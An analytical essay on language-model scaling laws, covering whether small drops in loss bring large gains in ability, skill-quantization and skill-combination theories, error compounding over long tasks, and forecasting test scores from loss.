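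Succi and colleagues anticipated the objection. They call the floor a "pedestal" and calculate a running exponent, the slope of the total loss on a logarithmic chart at each size, which falls from about one third towards zero as the model grows. If p is the floor's share of the loss at the smallest scale, the floor makes up more than half of the loss once N exceeds ((1 − p)/p)^3. This threshold is about 970,000 if the share is 1 percent and 729 if it is 10 percent, so modern models passed it long ago. Succi and colleagues conclude that the larger exponent is irrelevant to modern models.

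The algebra is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The running exponent would also fall to zero in a model approaching perfect prediction, so its fall doesn't show whether the method has stopped working or just has little error left to remove.

Still, irreducible loss gives the pessimist some support. Each doubling of compute removes 96.6 percent as much loss as the doubling before it under the 2020 law, but only 90 percent as much under the curve with a floor. After ten more doublings, or about a thousand times the compute, a further doubling would remove 71 percent as much loss as one does today under the 2020 law and 34 percent as much under the curve with a floor. A pessimist who drops the million-times figure and counts absolute reductions in loss therefore has the stronger argument.

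### Why a small developer might catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, build on exactly these absolute reductions. They ask what happens to the lead of a developer whose budget grows exponentially over a "meek" one that always spends $1,000 on training. Their model works as follows:

1. Both developers train on the same kind of text, divide their compute well, and get the loss that the curve above gives.
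2. A dollar buys more training each year. Hardware supplies 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, and better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much, so effective compute per dollar grows 3.9-fold for both developers.
3. The large developer also raises its spending about 3.6-fold a year, which makes its effective compute grow 14-fold. At the start, $1,000 buys each of them about 10^20 operations.
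4. Subtracting one loss from the other cancels the floor of 1.7. After t years, the gap is 0.85 × (3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)).

The table works this out for several years.

| Years | Large developer's budget | Small developer's reducible loss | Large developer's reducible loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 |
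| 10 | $340 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.036 | 0.002 | 0.034 |

The gap widens at first, peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the large developer is spending 200 million times as much by the fifteenth year. It shrinks because the large developer cannot go below the floor. Its lead can therefore never exceed the small developer's distance from the floor, which cheaper compute keeps reducing. With the much smaller exponent from OpenAI's 2020 study, the gap peaks after about ten years.

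The same table supports the opposite conclusion if one divides the developers' reducible losses instead of subtracting them. The small developer's reducible loss is 1.8 times the large one's after three years, 7 times after ten, and 19 times after fifteen. Measured as a ratio, the large developer's lead grows by about 22 percent a year indefinitely. Whether the small developer catches up therefore depends on which measure is used, and nothing in the model favors subtraction.

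Small developers may also benefit less from better algorithms than large ones do. Davidson explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that many improvements do little in small training runs and much more in large ones. Davidson's example, with invented numbers, is a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations, where the meek developer starts, and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If real improvements behave like this, the gap will peak later and close more slowly than the model predicts.

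Gundlach and colleagues expect faster convergence for people who only want to run a model. They estimate that the size of network a user can run at a fixed price per token grows ninefold a year. A network ten times larger takes a hundred times the compute to train, since its developer would also use ten times the text. Users therefore gain quickly on the best model and eventually can afford to run it, which closes the gap. This assumes that the model's owner will sell access at close to cost.

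### Whether the gap in loss measures a gap in ability

A gap of 0.034 in loss may or may not matter, so Gundlach and colleagues try two ways of translating loss into something more meaningful.

The first uses MMLU, the set of exam questions on which Chinchilla beat Gopher. They estimate each model's loss from its size and training text, then fit an S-shaped curve to the scores. As the loss falls, the score barely moves at first, then climbs quickly and finally levels off. The large developer's lead in exam scores therefore starts small, grows large and then disappears. For a task that requires five correct answers in a row, they raise the score to the fifth power, and the lead lasts longer.

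Some of this convergence is built into the curve, because any two models that keep improving will meet at its ceiling. That ceiling is at 80 percent because no model in their data scored higher, not because of a limit in the exam. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that every task does have a true ceiling, a maximum reliability that no model of any size can exceed, and that producing an answer token by token lowers it further because errors compound. Such a ceiling would eventually end the returns on that task, but how much room is left below it has to be determined task by task.

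Gundlach and colleagues also translate the gap in loss into the number of tokens of human text an ideal observer would need to see to tell, with 95 percent confidence, which of two models predicts it better. That number is about 2.65 divided by the gap, so it rises as the gap narrows, which they take as support for convergence. But the observer needs only about 13 tokens at the third year's gap of 0.201, and about 79, a short paragraph, at the fifteenth year's gap of 0.034. Real observers would need more text, but two models that an ideal observer can tell apart within a paragraph are hardly equivalent, and Gundlach and colleagues note that text on a specialised subject would separate them sooner.

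The benchmark data are thin. Gundlach and colleagues took scores on MMLU-Pro, a successor to MMLU, from a public leaderboard and compared the best model overall with the best one priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens. The gap was widest in 2023 and 2024 and has since narrowed considerably, as their model of running costs predicts. The data fit their prediction about training less well. Companies don't publish their training compute, so Gundlach and colleagues used parameter counts as a rough substitute, and on that basis the gap between small and large models seemed constant or growing. They call the evidence inconclusive. Even the narrowing by price is ambiguous, because a leading model that already answers most questions correctly has little room to improve its score.

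Ord makes a different comparison in *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*. He recalls that GPT-4 astonished people, while going from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 seemed to improve results by about half of one benchmark, which was slower than he had expected. But GPT-4.5 used only about ten times the compute of GPT-4, so Gwern's point about smaller steps applies. On the curve that Gundlach and colleagues use, ten times the compute removes 30 percent of the reducible loss, and 70 times removes 48 percent.

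### Tasks that average text leaves out

The convergence in the MIT model holds for a fixed distribution, meaning that the kind of text both developers train and test on never changes. A limited number of abilities help predict ordinary human writing, and the ones left for larger models to learn are increasingly rare. Gundlach and colleagues explain diminishing returns this way, and it is a plausible explanation for why the curve flattens.

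But the rare abilities could be the valuable ones. Very little text consists of sums, so learning the rules of arithmetic would barely lower a model's average loss. Gundlach and colleagues raise this example against their own argument. They add that small differences can decide a contest, as in a running race, and that a richer competitor can look for situations its rival has never encountered. They are also unsure whether their model applies when developers use reinforcement learning or text written by other models, because both change what a network learns, not only how well it learns.

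In experiments, Lourie and colleagues found that networks trained on the same mix of data had similar abilities when their loss was equal, even if their sizes, training lengths or designs differed. The mix determined how abilities developed as loss fell. This supports Gundlach and colleagues when two developers use the same mix. If a large developer pays for different data, its network's abilities develop differently, and the gap in loss between it and a small rival's network is no longer a good measure of their relative abilities.

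### Falling prices and rising budgets

Ord's calculation holds the price of compute constant, but that price is falling. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a LessWrong post, replies that algorithms improve about threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, so the effective compute a fixed budget buys grows tenfold every 1.6 years. At that rate, a developer that never raised its spending would halve its reducible loss in about three years. Even a millionfold increase in effective compute would take only about ten years.

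Ord is right that such improvements leave the exponent alone. But the exponent alone does not determine how fast models improve, and a cost that falls fourfold every year can make up for a very unfavourable exponent. The pessimist has to argue that either the fall in costs or the growth in spending will slow. Spending growth is certain to slow at some point, because a budget of $100 million that grew 3.6-fold a year would pass $200 billion in six years.

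Ord's main argument was that the steady gains from compute cannot last because they depend on exponentially growing inputs. He made it in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), a February exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum. He was neutral on whether the loss curves would continue to hold. He thought that adding chips to pretraining was already bringing fewer practical benefits, and he expected compute's contribution to AI progress to fall by about half.

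Another participant, Ben West, put OpenAI's answer to Ord. OpenAI had published two graphs showing its compute and revenue both tripling each year, and argued that better models attract more customers, whose payments fund the next increase. If value rises as fast as cost, it hardly matters that loss falls slowly. Ord doubted that the compute had caused the revenue. For compute to produce revenue in equal proportion, the exponent linking them would have to stay very close to 1, even though the exponent linking compute to loss is 0.05 and many other things affect sales. He thought it more likely that revenue determined how much compute the company could afford. His argument seems stronger, since compute and revenue rising together for a few years can't show how much revenue a larger purchase of chips would have produced.

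Ord's forecast is harder to judge. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he expected a slight slowdown in 2026 and an appreciable one from 2027. So far, pretraining progress, at least, has sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This is a rate per year, which a company can raise by spending more, so it does not refute Ord's claim about returns per unit of compute.

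### Capability in proportion to loss

All of these arguments start from a fact about loss and end with a conclusion about capability. Ord connects the two by defining accuracy as one divided by the loss, Coveney and Succi by treating loss as error, and Gundlach and colleagues by treating a narrow gap in loss as a narrow gap in capability. The conclusion follows only if equal reductions in loss bring roughly equal gains in capability everywhere on the curve.

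A weaker link between loss and capability is not enough to support the argument. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that most capabilities are monotonic functions of loss, which means that ability never falls as loss improves. An ability that hardly changes until the loss is close to the floor, and then rises sharply, would meet this condition, yet the argument would fail. The leading companies' interest in loss does not support the argument either. Pachocki considers loss key to understanding progress in AI, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that it can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but such a forecast can use a curve of any shape.

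As models grow, their capability can improve proportionally less or more than their loss does. *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) compared the percentage change in loss with the percentage change in accuracy as models grew. On MMLU, loss improved 48 times as fast as accuracy, which stayed almost flat, but on arithmetic, accuracy improved nearly four times as fast as loss. The MMLU result does not hold generally, since Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher than Gopher on the same exam with only slightly lower loss. Lourie and colleagues also found that the relation between loss and ability varied greatly between tasks, and that on some tasks ability did not rise steadily as loss fell.

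## How could a small drop in loss bring a large gain in ability?

A larger network could gain a lot of ability from a small drop in loss in at least three ways. It could learn many new skills that are rarely needed to predict ordinary text. It could get better at predicting the few tokens that determine whether an answer is right. It could also make slightly fewer mistakes at each step, which matters a lot in a task with hundreds of steps.

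### Skills that text needs less and less often

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, start from the idea that networks learn in separate pieces. A piece might be a fact, a small algorithm, or a rule such as how to continue a numbered list. They call each piece a quantum, after Max Planck's packets of energy, but "skill" will do here. A network either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the skills that text needs most often first. The power law in the loss then follows in five steps:

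1. Rank the skills by how often text needs them. The chance that a given token needs the k-th skill is proportional to k^−(α+1).
2. On tokens that need a particular skill, the loss is b if the network lacks the skill and a smaller number, a, if the network has it.
3. A network with the first n skills therefore has a mean loss of a, plus (b − a) times the chance that a token needs a skill the network lacks.
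4. That chance is proportional to the sum of k^−(α+1) over every k above n, which is close to n^−α / α. Reducible loss is therefore proportional to n^−α.
5. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the parameter count N, and reducible loss is proportional to N^−α.

The loss curve flattens, but the number of skills grows as fast as the network does. The table uses an exponent of 0.35, as in the corrected DeepMind fit, and assumes for illustration that a network with 1 billion parameters has 10,000 skills.

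| Parameters | Skills learned | New skills since the last row | Reducible loss (first row = 100) | Fall since the last row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10,000 | | 100 | |
| 2 billion | 20,000 | 10,000 | 78.5 | 21.5 |
| 4 billion | 40,000 | 20,000 | 61.6 | 16.9 |
| 8 billion | 80,000 | 40,000 | 48.3 | 13.3 |
| 16 billion | 160,000 | 80,000 | 37.9 | 10.4 |

The last doubling adds eight times as many skills as the first, yet it lowers the loss by only half as much.

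The number of skills grows more slowly with compute than with network size, because a larger network also needs more text. Michaud and colleagues assume that a network must see a minimum number of examples of a skill to learn it. Each further skill is rarer, so the text needed to learn n skills grows as n^(1+α). Compute is proportional to parameters times text, so it grows as n^(2+α). If α is 0.35, a network trained with ten times the compute learns about 2.7 times as many skills. Each doubling of compute still adds more new skills than the doubling before, but each skill takes more compute than the last.

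Whether this amounts to diminishing returns depends on how valuable the later skills are. Suppose the value of the k-th skill is proportional to k^−s. If s is 0, every skill is equally valuable, and each doubling of the network adds twice as much value as the one before. If s is 1, the thousandth skill is worth a thousandth as much as the first, and each doubling adds the same amount. If a skill's value is proportional to how often it is needed to predict text, s is 1.35, and the value added shrinks by 21.5 percent with each doubling, as does the reduction in loss.

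Nobody has measured s. A skill's rarity in text is a poor guide to it, since finding the flaw in a proof may be as rare as knowing who refereed a minor football match in 1974. If a network's new parameters were mostly used to store facts about football referees, it would gain many skills but few that people want.

### Evidence that skills are separate

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with 500 subtasks to check that the mechanism can work. Each input contains 100 bits and a marker that selects a subtask, and each subtask is to determine whether the sum of three particular bits is odd or even. Subtask frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4. Small networks trained on this task learned each subtask abruptly, after a period of no visible progress. The average loss over all 500 subtasks fell smoothly because the sudden drops came at different times.

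Gwern gives the same account in an online comment, *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*. On this view, the smooth loss curve is the average of hundreds or thousands of separate plateaus and breakthroughs, and scores on actual tasks are far more jagged.

The artificial task has separate skills because its designers built them in, but natural text may not have them. Michaud and colleagues took seven models from the public Pythia series, ranging from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters outside the embedding, and recorded each model's loss on about 10 million individual tokens. The loss fell sharply at one model size for some tokens, but fell gradually over several sizes for most. The theory can explain this by assuming that most tokens draw on many skills, but with that assumption it could fit almost any curve. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably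 that everything a network learns is discrete, and they concede that a smooth process might explain the data more simply.

They also tried to find the skills directly. For 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well, they calculated how training on each token would change the model's parameters, and grouped tokens that would change them in similar ways. Many groups made sense, such as one made up of places where the next token continues a sequence of numbers. If the groups are skills, their sizes should follow the power law in step 1, which on a logarithmic chart is a line with a slope of −(α+1). The Pythia models' loss had an exponent α of 0.083, so Michaud and colleagues expected a slope of −1.08 and measured −1.24.

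That test is weak because they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, which allows any exponent from about 0.04 to 0.44, including both Kaplan's 0.076 and DeepMind's 0.35. On the artificial task, where the true slope is −1.4, the method returned about −1.1. The expected slope is also debatable, because it is based on 0.083, which describes total loss, while step 5 concerns reducible loss. DeepMind's exponent for reducible loss would give an expected slope of −1.35, which is slightly closer to the measured one.

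The theory also predicts that if the exponent for size is α, the exponent for text should be α/(1+α), which is always smaller. DeepMind's original fit had exponents of 0.34 for size and 0.28 for text. The prediction for text was 0.25, which Michaud and colleagues counted as mildly encouraging. A year later Besiroglu's group corrected the fit, and the exponent for text became 0.37, larger than the one for size. Kaplan's exponent for text is also larger than his exponent for size. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps. In the artificial task, too, the networks learned rare subtasks sooner than predicted. The measured exponent for training steps was 0.45, while the theory predicted 0.29.

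Part of the trouble may be that the theory treats parameters and text as separate limits, with the scarcer one determining how many skills a network learns. Larger networks actually learn more from the same text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) keeps the idea of ranked skills but lets parameters and unique text jointly determine how many a network learns. Extra parameters then help more when there is more unique text, which is what Videau's group saw in training runs. Repeating text adds no new rare skills.

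### Combinations of skills

A skill is often useful only in combination with others. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) study how quickly a network becomes able to combine skills. They begin by asking why ten times the data changes a model's behaviour so much when it barely changes the loss.

They answer that most of the loss is irreducible and does not come from mistakes. The computer scientist Terry Winograd made this sentence famous: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Adult readers know that "they" means the councilmen. If a model gives each reading an even chance, its loss on the question of who feared violence is ln 2, or about 0.69, and all of it is reducible. Misunderstandings like this one add only to the reducible part of the loss, which roughly halves when parameters and text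 both grow tenfold.

The theory treats language as a large collection of short texts, each of which needs several skills drawn at random. It measures competence at a skill by how often the model correctly answers comprehension questions about texts that need it. The main result is easiest to see with invented numbers:

1. A network misunderstands 10 percent of short texts. From this, Arora and Goyal derive a minimum level of competence at most individual skills.
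2. Its developer makes the network and its training text ten times larger, and the failure rate halves to 5 percent.
3. Now join the texts in random pairs. About 10 percent of the pairs contain a failure, which was the smaller network's rate on single texts.
4. Each double text needs twice as many skills, so one can treat it as a text that needs pairs of skills. The guarantee that the smaller network gave for single skills therefore holds for pairs in the larger one.

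Another tenfold increase in both gives the same competence at combinations of four skills, and a third gives combinations of eight. Arora and Goyal imagine a model that can handle each of 10,000 skills singly after training on 10 billion tokens. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens would then handle most combinations of eight. There are about 10^32 of these, far more than any training text could contain, so the model must be combining skills in ways that did not appear in its training text.

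Growing the network and its text tenfold takes a hundred times the compute, so going from single skills to combinations of eight takes a million times as much. Whether that is a good return depends on the measure, because the combinations become only eight times longer while their number rises from 10^4 to 10^32.

The theory depends heavily on the assumption that a model's average loss on the comprehension questions closely tracks its reducible loss. Arora and Goyal prove only that suitable questions exist, and describe those questions as fairly artificial. If scaling reduces loss mostly by improving guesses of names and turns of phrase, comprehension could improve much more slowly than the theory predicts. The theory also doesn't predict how an overall fall in loss divides among subjects, so models might improve more slowly at mathematics than at newspaper prose. Its results are lower bounds,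 however, so actual models could do better.

### One decisive token in a thousand

Suppose a model writes a solution of 1,000 tokens to a physics problem, and at one point it has to choose between a plus and a minus. If a larger model gives the right sign a probability of 0.9 where the smaller one gave it 0.1, the loss on that token falls by

ln 0.9 − ln 0.1 = ln 9 = 2.197

Averaged over 1,000 tokens, the drop in loss is about 0.0022. If both models get everything else right, the larger model solves the problem nine times as often. The difference in loss between Chinchilla and Gopher was about twelve times as large as this drop. On the corrected curve, about 8 percent more compute could lower the loss of a network like Chinchilla by 0.0022.

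But a network could also lower its mean loss by 0.0022 by making every token 0.22 percent more probable, and nobody would notice. The calculation proves that a small drop in loss can bring a large gain in ability, but not that any particular drop does. There is also no reason to expect pretraining to improve predictions of the decisive token more than predictions of other tokens.

The distribution of losses over tokens gives some idea of where models can improve. In the Pythia models, tokens with almost no loss were by far the most common, and their share grew with model size. The mean loss depended mostly on much harder tokens, with losses of around 5 to 10 bits. Some of those are hard because the model misunderstands something, and others because nobody could have guessed them. Arora and Goyal point out that one can't separate the two kinds using the text alone, because that requires knowing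 how well people could have predicted it.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives more direct evidence that averaging the loss discards useful information. It describes a neural network that predicts a language model's future scores from changes in its losses on individual tokens. These predictions were more accurate than those from a standard S-shaped curve fitted to the average loss.

Models trained on the same data have similar abilities when their average loss is equal, a regularity that Lourie and colleagues rely on. Two such models are therefore unlikely to have equal averages because one is good at predicting decisive tokens and the other at predicting trivial ones. But this regularity doesn't show how steeply ability rises as loss falls.

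### The last fractions of loss

Gwern made a bolder version of the argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay about GPT-3. In Gwern's account, a network that learns to predict text picks up shallow patterns before deep ones. Guessing the next character at random gives a loss of 8 bits. Learning which letters are common brings this down to about 5 bits, and learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4. Learning which words go together takes it below 3, and by about 2 bits the network's sentences start to make sense.

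After that, even improvements that matter a great deal to meaning barely reduce the loss. Gwern's example is a sentence about a woman named Janelle who ate some ice cream because "she", or "he", likes sweet things. A model with no grasp of pronouns guesses between the two and loses one bit. The sentence has about 73 characters, so the mistake adds only 0.014 bits per character to the loss, though any human reader would notice it. Forgetting that someone in a story died ten sentences ago adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. The abilities that still separate a good model from a perfect one must therefore include understanding cause and effect, inferring other people's motives and following long chains of logic.

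Gwern compares the effect of a small drop in loss to human decisions. Nearly everyone can pick up a mug or walk down a flight of stairs, and such actions make up most of a life. People differ in rare decisions, and one bad decision among millions can put someone in prison. A small improvement in average judgement matters a lot if it comes from making those rare decisions better.

The essay also explains why a network would learn to reason instead of memorising. Memorising a few thousand sums takes less room in a network than a general method for addition, so a small network with little data memorises. Once the training text contains enough different sums, the general method takes less room than memorising them all.

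Gwern's main evidence was the jump in ability from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which the essay associates with a halving of the loss from about 3.3 to 1.73. But the first figure seems to be in bits and the second in natural logarithms. Converted to natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss is about 2.3, so the fall is about 25 percent, and the two losses were still measured on different test text. This correction helps Gwern's case, since the same gain in ability then came with a smaller drop in loss. Gwern acknowledges that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, or could say what the next drop would bring.

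It also lists reasons for doubt. Learning to reason from text might require more text than exists, or networks might keep learning surface facts and never anything deeper. Gwern says the argument had always felt a little like a magic trick until GPT-3 made it look right.

In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2021) used the same argument as a reason for doubt. If the deepest abilities come last, they might lie in a range of loss just above the floor, so narrow that researchers would need far larger test sets to distinguish it from noise. Scaling will work if today's models need one more factor of ten in scale to reach that range, but not if they need a hundred such factors. This worry is serious because the loss curve is so flat. On the corrected curve, removing nine tenths of Chinchilla's remaining reducible loss takes about 400,000 times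 the compute. The idea that the last bits are the most valuable is therefore compatible with both rapid progress and almost none.

A newer result also gives reason to doubt that low loss requires deep understanding. Gwern put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character, and asked how anyone could deny full understanding to a model that predicted text better than that. In Greene's test, a Qwen3 model with only 4 billion parameters compressed recent news to 0.66 bits per byte, and a byte of English is roughly one character. Yet that model is far from matching a person at every job that involves text. The comparison is rough, because news is formulaic and the human figure comes from other text. Still, it suggests that a network can make up for weak reasoning with a vast memory for names and phrases, and that some of the last reductions in loss require little understanding.

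### Mistakes over a long task

The compounding argument is that a small gain in accuracy per token can greatly improve a model's success on tasks with many steps. A reader writing as janus made an early version of it to nostalgebraist in a comment on the 2021 essay. If a task takes 100 tokens and any bad one ruins it, a model that gets 90 percent of tokens right almost never succeeds. At 99 percent it succeeds 37 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent about 90 percent of the time.

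Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned this into a formula for the length of task that a model can complete. They assume that the model gets each step right with the same probability p, whatever happened before, and that it never recovers from a mistake. The probability of completing H steps is then p^H. Setting this to one half and taking logarithms gives

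H = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Errors per 10,000 steps | Length at 50 percent success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 7 steps |
| 99% | 100 | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 50 | 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 10 | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 1 | 6,931 steps |

When p is close to 1, the length is about 0.693 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Going from 99 to 99.5 percent accuracy therefore doubles the length of task the model can finish, though the gain looks trivial on a test of single steps. Starting from a length of one step, each doubling requires accuracy to rise from 50 percent to 71, 84, 92, 96, 98 and then 99 percent. A chart of accuracy alone would look like diminishing returns. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can therefore make progress appear to slow when it hasn't, and that task length may be a better guide to economic value, since employers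 often pay people for their time.

The formula takes accuracy per step as given, though, and doesn't show how fast accuracy improves as a network grows. Suppose the error rate per step falls in proportion to reducible loss. Ten times the compute removes about a third of that loss, so the model can finish tasks only 1.5 times as long. Doubling the length takes about 49 times the compute. Compounding turns shrinking gains in accuracy into a constant percentage gain in length for each doubling of compute, which is better than the accuracy chart suggests, but that percentage is still small if the exponent is small. The research group METR found that the tasks leading models could finish were doubling in length every seven months, much faster than this calculation allows, so errors must have been falling faster than loss or models must have been recovering from more of them.

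As nostalgebraist pointed out in reply to janus, the effect is dramatic only while accuracy passes through the range where a task of that length goes from hopeless to feasible. For short, easy tasks, models passed that range long ago. Many wrong tokens also make a text awkward without ruining it, which may be why the general quality of models' writing has improved smoothly.

### A simple task made longer

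To see whether model size helps with long tasks, Sinha and colleagues designed one that requires almost no knowledge or planning. They gave each model a list of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total without writing out any reasoning.

Sinha and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and three of Gemma3, from 4 to 27 billion. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, so a test of single steps would have shown little benefit from extra size. Over many turns, however, the larger models in both families kept the total correct for considerably longer. The benefits of size did not seem to be shrinking, but the researchers chose not to fit a scaling law because they had at most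 four sizes in a family.

When the researchers asked a smaller Gemma3 model for many answers at each turn and took the most common one, it improved only slightly and did not match the larger model. The models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers when each task was given separately, but they failed when they had to do both while keeping track of a total.

Even the best model, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50 percent success within 15 turns. By the formula, a model with a constant accuracy of 99 percent would last 69 turns, and one that lasted 15 would have an accuracy of about 95.5 percent. The models started well above 95.5 percent, so their accuracy must have dropped as the task went on.

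### When one error leads to another

Sinha and colleagues traced part of the drop to the models' own mistakes. They rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The models made more new errors when the record contained more errors. This is probably because pretraining teaches a model to continue text in the same way, and text full of mistakes usually continues with more.

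Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors, so size largely solved the problem of handling long text. But their accuracy still fell when the record contained errors, and larger models seemed, if anything, more susceptible. The formula is too optimistic for models like these, because an early error lowers p for the rest of the task.

Reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to think in writing before they answer, did not have the problem. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 stayed equally accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier total was wrong. This might be because reinforcement learning rewards success rather than imitation, or because the models start each turn without their earlier reasoning. Deleting old turns from the record helped the ordinary models, which somewhat favours the second explanation.

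Written reasoning also lengthened the task that a model could do in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add a handful of numbers at once when it had to answer directly, while R1, its reasoning version, managed over 100. Among the leading models of 2025, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80 percent accuracy and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. R1 is no larger than V3, so its gain did not come from a bigger network. Size still mattered among reasoning models, since larger Qwen3 models lasted for more turns when each turn involved ten words.

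Errors can also depend on one another in a way that makes the formula underestimate success. Suppose a model gets every step right on half of all tasks and 98 percent of steps right on the other half, for an average of 99 percent. It completes 62 percent of 69-step tasks, while the formula predicts 50 percent, and its success rate never falls below one half however long the tasks become. Real tasks vary at least this much in difficulty, so average accuracy per step doesn't determine how long a task a model can finish.

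Recovering from mistakes matters even more. If a model with 99 percent accuracy notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, only one step in a thousand leaves an uncorrected error, and the length of task it can complete half the time rises from 69 to 693 steps. Moderate skill at checking work therefore has the same effect as a tenfold cut in errors. But this skill is hard to get just by asking for it. When Sinha and colleagues told models to re-check the total at every turn, some ran out of room for text and others made new mistakes during the check.

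In much practical work, people can undo their mistakes. For example, a programmer can restore the previous version of a program if the new one fails its tests. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 71 research and engineering tasks in which models worked for hours with feedback and kept their best result so far, so a later error could not lower the score. Progress slowed because the models found improvements less often. Between the first and last periods measured, the average score rose from 38.3 to 44.9 out of 100, while the share of models still improving on a typical task fell from 83 to 48 percent. The study varied running time, not network size, but it means that on such tasks a larger network would need to come up with better ideas as well as make fewer errors per step.

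## Does a model's loss predict what it can do?

Loss is a good guide to which of two similar models is more capable, but a poor guide to what either can do. Developers can forecast a planned model's loss fairly well before paying to train it, so if each level of loss corresponded to a known set of abilities, they could forecast the model's abilities too.

### From compute to loss to score

Developers usually forecast a planned model's test score in two steps. First, they train a series of small models, fit a curve of loss against training compute, and use it to predict the planned model's loss. Then they give the small models the test, fit a curve of score against loss, and use it to estimate the planned model's score from its predicted loss.

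The score curve is usually S-shaped, like the one that Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson fitted to MMLU. The table combines their loss curve with an invented score curve for a test on which guessing gives 25 percent:

score = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(10 × (L − 2.2)))

Here L is the loss, and a model with a loss of 2.2 is halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

| Training compute (operations) | Loss | Fall since the last row | Score | Gain since the last row |
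|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 2.914 | | 25.1% | |
| 10^20 | 2.550 | 0.365 | 27.2% | 2.1 points |
| 10^21 | 2.295 | 0.255 | 45.9% | 18.7 points |
| 10^22 | 2.116 | 0.179 | 77.3% | 31.4 points |
| 10^23 | 1.991 | 0.125 | 91.7% | 14.4 points |
| 10^24 | 1.904 | 0.087 | 96.3% | 4.6 points |

Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, but the gain in test score grows from 2 points to 31 before it shrinks. The loss curve does not show where the gains on a test like this stop growing and start to shrink.

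The example also shows why such forecasts are difficult. A developer who had only the models in the first two rows would see scores of 25.1 and 27.2 percent. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance typically shifts a score by about 1.4 points. The developer could barely tell that the score had begun to rise, and could not tell how steep the rise would be.

### How well the forecasts have worked

The best-known early forecasts are in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute to accurately predict GPT-4's loss on the company's own code. It also used models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute to accurately predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python programming exercises.

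OpenAI based its coding forecast on compute, however, not on loss. It took the logarithm of each model's success rate on each problem, averaged these over the problems, and found that the average approached zero as a power law in compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems because nobody can estimate the success rate of small models that almost never solve them. It sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and the forecast was wrong mainly on the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

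Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, did go through loss. They trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. For the second step they used an exponential curve instead of an S-shaped one:

error rate = ε − k × e^(−γL)

The constants ε, k and γ come from the fit. In this formula, each successive equal cut in loss lowers the error rate by more than the last, which is the opposite of what the pessimistic case assumes. The formula describes an average over 17 tests in fairly small models, and the acceleration must eventually stop because an error rate can't go below zero.

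Gadre's group forecast the average error rate of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, using about a twentieth of the compute needed to train it. The forecast was within 0.05 percent of the true value for one collection of training text and within 3 percent for the other two. Forecasts for single tests were much worse, missing by between 2 and 82 percent. If the true error rate on a test were 30 percent, a miss of 80 percent could mean a forecast of 54 percent. The average is probably easier to predict because tests improve at different points and some of the misses cancel. But when the researchers left one model, with 1.4 billion parameters, out of the second fit, the miss on the average grew from 0.05 to 10.6 percent, so the smaller figure may be partly luck.

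Meta used the full method, including the S-shaped curve, to forecast how the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, would perform on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. The small runs used at most 10^22 operations each, and the finished model used 3.8 × 10^25, at least 3,800 times as many. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the forecast was only slightly too low.

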